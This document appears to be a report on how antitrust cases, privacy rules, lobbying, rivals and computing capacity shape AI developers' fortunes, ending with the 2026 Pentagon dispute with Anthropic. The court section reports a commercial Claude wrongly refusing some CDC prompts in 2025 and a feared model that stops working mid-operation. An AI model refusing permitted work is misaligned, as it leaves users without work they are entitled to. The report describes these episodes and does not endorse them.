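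Microsoft's competitors had mixed results after the settlement. Companies in its two strong markets had averaged 3.4 patents a year before the settlement, and afterward they filed 4.2 more a year than the comparison group. But their profits as a share of sales fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to that group, they did not launch more products, and new companies did not enter in large numbers. Thatchenkery and Katila think that Microsoft had been providing tools and visibility that its competitors now had to pay for themselves. The fall in profits faded over ten years, while the rise in patents lasted. The sample is small and a few companies held most of the patents, although the results held up under many checks. The study also leaves out search engines and phones, so it cannot show that the case helped Google.

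Microsoft also had problems that the government did not cause. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) traces the company's decisions through internal documents and earlier histories. In April 1994, staff proposed that Microsoft build a browser, but senior managers declined because they expected more profit from a closed online service of their own. A small group carried on in secret with few resources, and Gates changed his mind only in spring 1995, when Netscape was far ahead.

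Microsoft then built an internet division of 4,500 people, which soon came into conflict with the rest of the company. The browser team wanted Internet Explorer on every computer, including old ones and Apple's. The Windows team wanted it only on the newest Windows, to give people a reason to upgrade. To get AOL, the largest internet provider, to distribute Internet Explorer, Microsoft gave AOL a place on the Windows desktop, and Microsoft's own online service lost ground as a result.

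Langlois uses this history to argue that Microsoft failed to dominate the internet because of its structure and strategy. It put Internet Explorer under managers whose main concern was Windows, which left an opening for Google's Chrome. He cites Microsoft's later purchase of Nokia, once the world's largest maker of mobile phones, as evidence that the company was not timid.

IBM's history supports Langlois on this point. The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982. IBM's personal computer had 26% of the market in 1983, but other divisions complained that it was hurting the company's reputation and taking their sales, and by 1985 IBM had ended the personal computer unit's independence. Other manufacturers took over the market, so IBM lost its lead after the lawsuit had ended. Scrutiny did matter to an earlier decision, however. In 1968 IBM announced that it would change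 its practice of bundling software with hardware, and an engineer involved recalled that managers wanted both to compete better and to avoid a lawsuit.

The case probably slowed Microsoft in markets where it relied on tying other products to its operating system. The stronger claim, that Google owes its rise to the case, is unproven. Microsoft's slow start with browsers came several years before the 1998 lawsuit, so its internal problems were real. But that history doesn't show whether, without the lawsuit, Microsoft would have used Windows against Google as it had against Netscape.

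In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi draw a different lesson from the large technology companies: fines and cases lasting many years come too late to restore competition. They point out that Meta's shares jumped more than 20% just after senators berated its chief executive in early 2024. That example is weak because Meta had also just reported strong earnings. The companies' continued dominance through years of litigation is better evidence.

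### A privacy law for everyone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use personal data. It applies to both small and large companies, so it is a good test of whether a uniform rule favours leading firms.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%, according to the paper's published version. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing shares of companies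 owned by Google and Facebook.

A leading company can gain share in this way while losing business. Suppose websites have 100 contracts with vendors and the leader holds 50. If the law cuts the total to 85 and the leader keeps 46, its share rises from 50% to 54%, although it has four fewer contracts.

Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A study that ended after a few weeks would have greatly overstated the law's effect on competition. The data record which vendors a website uses but not what it pays them, so they cannot show how much revenue moved to Google.

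Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law until six months after it and found a similar pattern. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained share in advertising and analytics. Websites outside the law's reach also cut their use of vendors, so a study that used them as an unaffected comparison group would underestimate the law's effect.

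The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may have done more damage to companies that did not yet exist than to existing ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The loss of existing apps is less serious than it sounds because most apps have few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which of them will succeed. The study also estimates that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, but that figure depends on an economic model of how new apps succeed or fail, and it leaves out whatever consumers gained in privacy.

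These studies support the prediction that the cost of complying weighs most on small companies. However, large vendors may also have gained because website owners who were unsure what a new law required felt safer with a well-known supplier.

### How much lobbying achieves

AT&T lobbied successfully to avoid a break-up, and people remember the case partly because the lobbying worked. A fair test of lobbying's effect must also include the campaigns that failed.

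Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They chose the issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they were working on, so the issues were not limited to famous fights. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in the two sides' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

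One reason is that wealthy interests often oppose each other. Another is that changing a policy is much harder than keeping it, so a company that wants nothing to happen starts with an advantage. The study may understate the power of money because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, and because the 98 issues would not include an idea that business blocked before anyone lobbied on it.

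Heavy spending on lobbying can make sense even if it rarely works. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied energy companies' lobbying on all federal energy bills in the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang estimated that the spending had a very small effect on whether a bill passed, but that its average return was more than 130%.

If a bill would cost a company $1 billion, and spending $5 million on lobbying lowers its chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected saving is $10 million, twice the outlay. Yet the lobbying will almost certainly not change whether the bill passes, and a researcher comparing bills with and without such lobbying would need tens of thousands of them to detect the effect. Baumgartner's and Kang's findings are therefore compatible. Kang's 130% figure depends on a model of how companies decide what to spend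 and on data from one industry in one Congress, so there is little reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. Neither study covers election spending, which the cryptocurrency industry has since used on a large scale.

### What applies to AI

Kang's reasoning applies to AI companies, since a single rule can be worth billions to them. Large lobbying budgets therefore do not prove large influence, and a company whose lobbying keeps failing may still be spending sensibly. The return on AI lobbying is harder to predict, partly because AI is now a more prominent subject than most energy bills were.

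The GDPR results should apply best to rules that cost every developer about the same, or that leave business customers unsure which AI products they can legally use. In both cases, customers may switch to the largest suppliers. The results are less relevant to laws that exempt small developers. Vendor use also recovered quickly after GDPR, so the effects of an AI law in its first few months may not last.

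The antitrust cases are harder to apply to AI developers because they moved slowly. AT&T's case took seven years, and Microsoft's took more than three from filing to settlement. AI developers can lose a technical lead within months, so a court may order a remedy for a market that no longer exists. Managers' caution could matter more than the judgment, because it can begin as soon as an investigation does. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect faster than any lawsuit could. Neither AT&T nor Microsoft faced a comparable order, so their histories cannot be used to estimate how quickly customers return after one.

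The economics of AI also differ from those of software in the 1990s. In *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) note that an extra copy of a browser cost almost nothing, while every use of an AI model takes computing power. They also note that many people use several AI products, whereas most used a single browser. This use of several products should help rivals when scrutiny slows a leading developer, but rivals may not benefit if they lack the spare computing power to serve customers who want to leave.

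Economic consultants Chan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing power from outside suppliers, and that two of the three largest cloud providers, Google and Microsoft, also compete with them. Scrutiny of an independent developer could therefore strengthen companies that are already much larger. The AT&T decree suggests that forced sharing has limits too, since its free patents helped only inventors who could reach customers without selling to AT&T. If a government made a leading developer share its models, companies that build applications might benefit a great deal, but a would-be competitor would still need a way to reach users.

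Importance to national security has become a less predictable source of protection for companies. The Defense Department's dependence on AT&T helped save the company from a break-up. Anthropic's models also matter to the military, but the company was still subject to the June order, which used a national-security power. Being important to national security gives a company influence over the government, but it also gives the government more reasons to control the company.

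## What company accounts and market data show about rivals and computing capacity

Judging how much a government measure slowed an AI developer requires knowing how the company was growing and what else was holding it back. Anthropic's growth and constraints became much easier to assess on 26 October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must file this document, which includes its prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Buyers of the shares can sue over false figures in it, so the figures deserve more trust than leaks and press releases. OpenAI is still private, and most of what is known about its finances comes from leaks.

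### Anthropic's growth and its slower third quarter

Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue at about $1 billion in early 2025 and over $5 billion by August. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was heading for nearly $10 billion and had told investors the figure could reach $70 billion by 2028. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, come to $68 billion, almost matching the 2028 figure two years early.

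The October filing covered only the first half of 2026. A week later, Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the amendment's figures. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The computing figures come from the research firm Sacra or are calculated from its totals and ratios.

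| Anthropic in 2026, in millions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Increase on the previous quarter | – | 6,824 | 5,401 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1,667 | +974 | −567 |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | about 3,400 | about 5,600 | 9,863 |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

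Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the third quarter was the first in which the company added fewer dollars of sales than in the quarter before. The company partly attributes the slowdown to lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts, which it says reduced revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that sum back raises third-quarter growth only to 52%, so the lower prices and discounts account for about 5 points of the 97-point slowdown. Much of the rest was unavoidable, because a company growing 144% every quarter would multiply its sales 35 times in a year.

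The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers more reasons in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026): users disliked several Claude models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable's data-retention rules caused trouble, and AI use may dip in summer. The June order that took two Claude models offline fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when growth was fastest, although any customers it drove away would have been missing in the third. Growth swung by nearly 100 points for several reasons at once, so quarterly accounts cannot show whether a government measure reduced it by a few points.

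The slowdown may have been sharper than the quarterly totals show. Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that monthly sales barely grew from July to September. If Anthropic sold $2.2 billion in April, $3.7 billion in May and $5.65 billion in June, and then stayed at June's level, the two quarters would total $11.55 billion and $16.95 billion, almost exactly the reported figures. Steady growth of 14% a month would also fit, but only if April's sales were $3.4 billion, more than twice the monthly average for January to March. Blodget's view that most of the rise came in spring is therefore plausible, though his monthly figures are estimates.

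### Paying extra for computing capacity

Anthropic isn't short of money. Nolan reports that on 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. On 10 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a stock offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, worth about $61 billion at the middle of that range. The final sale was larger and at a higher price, and it raised $81 billion, most of it for the company and a little for existing shareholders. Investors had access to long warnings about regulation when they agreed to the higher price, but they might have paid even more without that risk, so the price doesn't show that they thought it was small.

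Computing capacity was harder to get. The amended prospectus attributes the third-quarter loss primarily to $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year ones. That $5.0 billion is about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter.

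This premium is the best evidence that a shortage of computing capacity was limiting Anthropic, since a company with idle chips would not pay extra for more. If short-term capacity cost 50% more than capacity under long contracts, a figure used only for illustration, Anthropic would have paid $5.0 billion for chips that would otherwise have cost $3.3 billion. That is an extra $1.7 billion in a single quarter to have them sooner.

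It is less certain that the shortage was limiting sales. A company with more orders than it can fill usually raises its prices, and Anthropic cut some of its own, though it may have had other reasons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company offers cheaper tokens to business customers that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, and newer models may also cost less to run. Sacra notes that the computing bill covers more than answering customers' requests, so if sales really did level off after June, much of the new capacity may have gone into research and training. Capacity was probably holding back Anthropic's next models in the third quarter, whether or not it was also limiting sales of current ones.

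When capacity limits sales, it can hide the effect of rivals and regulators. Suppose customers want $20 billion worth of Claude in a quarter and Anthropic has the chips to serve $17 billion. A competitor takes $1 billion of that demand, and a government order blocks another $1 billion. Sales stay at $17 billion because the remaining $18 billion of demand still exceeds what Anthropic can supply. During such a shortage, company accounts are a poor guide to the harm from competitors or government orders, at least until the waiting customers give up.

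Anthropic is trying to end the computing shortage with purchase commitments and leases that totaled $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay much of this no matter how little customers use Claude, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic sold in the previous three months.

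Because of these contracts, the harm a future government order would do to Anthropic depends on when it comes. An order that removes customers while chips are scarce may cost Anthropic little, since other customers are waiting to use the capacity. The same order could be far more damaging once the data centres are built, because Anthropic would still have to pay for them with fewer customers.

Several of the companies that sell Anthropic computing capacity also compete with it. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft at $389.9 billion or more, and Rijo puts the Google cloud commitment alone at about $121.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that the SpaceX contracts carry a 90-day notice period. These rivals could therefore limit Anthropic by keeping chips for their own models, as well as by winning its customers. They also have a reason to keep supplying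 it, since Anthropic is one of their largest buyers. Even if they do, competition raises the price of chips, because every leading developer is trying to train its next model at the same time.

### What Anthropic warns investors about

The risk factors section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and runs to 69,800 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Its warnings cover all three limits at issue here.

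Anthropic warns in its filing that competition may force it to cut token prices, which would leave less revenue for each dollar spent on computing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve AI themselves. Anthropic also says that it depends on outside computing providers and needs to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

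On regulation, the prospectus warns that Anthropic's political environment and public positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the forms this might take:

- investigations, and enforcement that similar competitors might not face
- worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff
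- a return of the Commerce Department's export controls
- a Federal Trade Commission inquiry
- antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom

Nolan adds that the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The number of pages each risk gets is a poor guide to its importance. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that left out a material risk, and a warning in the prospectus helps its lawyers defend it. Because adding a warning costs almost nothing and omitting one could cost billions, lawyers include dangers that they think unlikely. The disputes with the government also take more space to describe because they involve several agencies and courts, while a sentence is enough to say that chips are scarce. The order of the risks is a poor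 guide too, because lawyers group them by subject. Mowshowitz found most of the document to be repetitive boilerplate, although he thought a few parts mattered a great deal.

The warning about disproportionate action also needs care because Anthropic is in dispute with the government and benefits if readers believe that the government is singling it out. The filing is good evidence that the company and its lawyers consider selective action possible, but determining whether the government has treated Anthropic worse than its competitors requires comparing what each company did and what happened to it.

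Warnings are more useful when they contain a number or name a specific event. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). It said that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. At the third quarter's level of sales, that share would be worth $850 million to $1.2 billion, more than the loss from price cuts. This limit on growth comes from the company's own rules, although it may enforce them partly because it fears regulators.

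### OpenAI's revenue stops growing

OpenAI's revenue grew by about the same percentage as Anthropic's in the third quarter. It rose by roughly 50%, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI.

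| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable. Cape Fear Advisors found that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider's marketplace, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the provider's share. If OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales, the ratio of 1.7 exaggerates Anthropic's lead.

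OpenAI's run-rate revenue then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's internal target. These figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). In October, OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to Huxiu.

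OpenAI's flat revenue has three possible explanations that do not involve a regulator. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but this can explain only the end of the period, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Competition is a more likely explanation for October, when customers could choose among strong models from Anthropic and Google. Demand may also have paused across the market. Ramp's customers barely raised their spending on tokens at either OpenAI or Anthropic that month, which does not look like switching between the two.

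OpenAI's run-rate is imprecise. Landymore describes it as combining income from current subscriptions with a projection of customers' use over a year, while Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to say how it calculates the figure. A run-rate taken at the end of a quarter of fast growth will also be higher than four times that quarter's sales. OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, while four times its sales for the quarter was about $40 billion.

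OpenAI is more constrained by money than Anthropic, though not yet severely. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which Huxiu reports is 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it holds $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. But investors have become less willing to fund it. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, while Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion that month. A company that falls behind its rivals may therefore have to pay more for its next data centres or build fewer.

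### Market shares and how easily customers switch

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger by revenue than by the usual measures of market share. In October, Ramp's count of which businesses pay each provider put Anthropic only about four percentage points ahead. But Anthropic took in about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue in the third quarter, even though OpenAI's total includes ChatGPT's huge consumer business. Ramp's count doesn't measure how much each firm spends, and Anthropic earns a lot from heavy users. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in over $1 million in the past year, and about 250 had each brought in over $10 million.

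OpenAI has a large lead in consumer use but earns less per user. On 2 December it announced that it had passed 100 million paying subscribers, about one for every ten weekly users. Huxiu puts OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion, about 6% of the company's total.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, runs them as coding agents and compares their scores and costs. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, which it published in November 2026, reports that Google's new model scored in line with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. These comparisons show what customers can choose from, not what they buy. One sign of competition for sales is that OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, according to Huxiu.

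Some customers can switch models more easily than others. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending on models through APIs, the interfaces that let software call a model directly. GPT-6 had taken 23.9% at the same stage after its release. Some buyers may have stayed with older OpenAI models, so OpenAI's total share may not have fallen as much. According to Forlini, Google's Neon gained share on OpenRouter soon after the model's release. OpenRouter sends each request to whichever model the user selects, so its users can switch with almost no effort, and their choices are a poor guide to those of large companies that have built a model into their own software.

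Those companies are harder to win over. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's business customers as "stickier" than consumer subscribers. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%. This mostly reflects how much more AI each customer is using, so it is weak evidence of loyalty. The figure would be the same if half of the customers had left and the rest were spending 18 times as much. The discounts Anthropic now offers for multi-year contracts are better evidence of how it sees the risk of losing customers, because it would have less reason to offer them if it were confident that customers would stay.

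### Falling prices and short leads

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* gives the example of a PhD-level science test. A score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall is an extreme example, far larger than the average rate would produce.

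A 13-fold annual fall is equivalent to a 47% fall every quarter, yet Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter cost it only about 3% of its sales. Both figures can be true because customers keep moving to newer models. A developer's old model loses its value within months, but the developer can keep charging high prices if it always has a better one to sell. Delaying a release is therefore expensive, because competitors can meanwhile offer the same quality as the developer's current model for much less. In November, OpenAI undercut its own GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

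The lead itself was short in autumn 2026. Two indexes combine many benchmarks into one score.

| Date | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place on 28 October | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the record, at 169 |
| 9 November | – | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sets a record of 174 |
| 17–18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 is first and GPT-6.2 Astra second | GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Claude Fable 5.2 |

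The top model on the Artificial Analysis index changed at least twice in three weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was open only to selected users, held first place for at most 21 days. On Epoch's index, the record changed hands once, when Anthropic raised it by five points. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so this gain equaled about four months of ordinary progress. OpenAI matched the new record eight days after Anthropic set it because OpenAI already had a model of similar strength almost ready.

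These changes support Goldstein and Salib's view that leads in AI are short, but they don't support the part of their argument about cheap imitation. The companies trading places were three of the richest developers in the world, each with its own new model. A start-up could not have done the same. The indexes also miss differences that matter to buyers. When Epoch's staff graded the two tied models on tasks from their own work, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

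Because these leads are short, a government delay can take up much of one. The June order lasted 18 days, almost as long as Gemini 4 Carbon could have spent in first place. But a company may keep its customers after losing its lead. Anthropic still led on Ramp's measure in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra overtook its best model on many tests.

### Why fast growth can hide strong competition

A company in a fast-growing market can lose a great deal of business to competitors and still grow quickly, so Anthropic's growth of more than 1,000% in a year does not show that its rivals were barely a problem. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on AI models and the leader has 60% of the sales, or $6 billion. A year later, the market has reached $40 billion and the leader's share has fallen to 40%. Its sales have grown by 167% to $16 billion. Had it kept its share, its sales would have grown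 by 300% to $24 billion, so it has lost $8 billion in sales to competitors.

Competition may also enlarge the market, since lower prices and better models attract new buyers. A leader without rivals might have a larger share of a much smaller market. It would also have less need to spend so heavily on training its next model. Some of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter is therefore a cost of competition, though the accounts record it as a cost of chips.

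## What happened when governments restricted models, contracts and data centres

When a government restricts one company but not its competitors, it creates a natural experiment, because researchers can compare the companies before and after the restriction. The comparison shows the restriction's effect only if nothing else changed for just one of them at the same time, which is rarely the case in AI.

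Italy's order against OpenAI came closest to a clean test of such restrictions. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It held that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. They found that the Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

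Competitors had little chance to win these users. Google's chatbot did not reach the European Union until July 2023, and Microsoft's ran on OpenAI's model. When the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026, customers could switch to an equally strong model in minutes, so the Italian case is a poor guide to the effects of those actions.

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down, based mostly on facts that neither side disputes. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms of use allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but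 barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits, because it could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI, but only Anthropic was penalised for refusing the clause.

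On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

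Hegseth's announcement went much further than the designation, which only excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. Read literally, the announcement would have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide it with computing capacity and also work for the US military. The agreement at the centre of the dispute was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 came to $33 billion.

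### What Anthropic lost

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude on 27 February, when the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. The Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. A partner whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what the government's actions meant for them.

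Accounts of Anthropic's total losses conflict. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars. In the court record, however, the company forecast that it would lose "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue if the restrictions took full effect. The restrictions did not take full effect because the District Court suspended most of them on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's announcement.

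Accounts of the contracts also conflict. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the court file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March. But government lawyers later told the District Court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, and argued that the company had therefore suffered little harm. Judge Rita Lin replied that the contracts survived because of her injunction.

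The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In mid-June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). It did not put a value on those workflows in the announcement, and it had an interest in showing that it could do without Claude. On this evidence, Anthropic lost much of its military business and at least one valuable piece of civilian work, but the loss of billions is still a forecast.

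Other parts of the government kept buying. According to April news reports cited in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. Investors still valued the company at $965 billion in May, although the injunction was already protecting it.

### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

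| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District Court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals, Washington, D.C. |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: suspended | 8 April: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Pending in November 2026 | – | Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case |

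In August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

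The government's remaining claim, that it could no longer trust the company, rested largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin also pointed to an email sent on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which the Pentagon official who wrote the memo told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage military systems.

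In September, the appeals court reached the opposite result, partly because the laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system. Section 4713 also covers anyone who may "manipulate" one, and the majority read that word as requiring no bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on this reading, Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its motives. A supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract can therefore count as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

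On free speech, though, the courts disagree about why the government acted. The appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon was worried about reliability, particularly that an overly constrained model might stop working during an operation. The finding that Anthropic cannot reach an installed model does not remove this concern, because training can make a model refuse requests on its own. A similar problem occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were deliberate.

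However, reliability alone is a weak explanation for what the government did. It would justify buying another model for military operations, but not telling the State Department to stop using Claude or ordering military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

Since March, the Pentagon has been able to exclude Anthropic from purchases covered by section 4713, and the September ruling left that power in place. The August ruling, which blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, was still in effect on the day of the appeals court's decision, according to ABC News. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour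 of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

The September ruling may also affect Anthropic's competitors. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, warns that the ruling leaves any vendor open to the same penalty as Anthropic if the Pentagon considers its licence terms too strict. If the ruling stands, OpenAI and Google would take the same risk by insisting on limits in their licences.

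### The order against Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June did more immediate damage, because it took Anthropic's best products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from every customer at once. The two share an underlying model. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic built safeguards into Fable to keep ordinary users from accessing those abilities.

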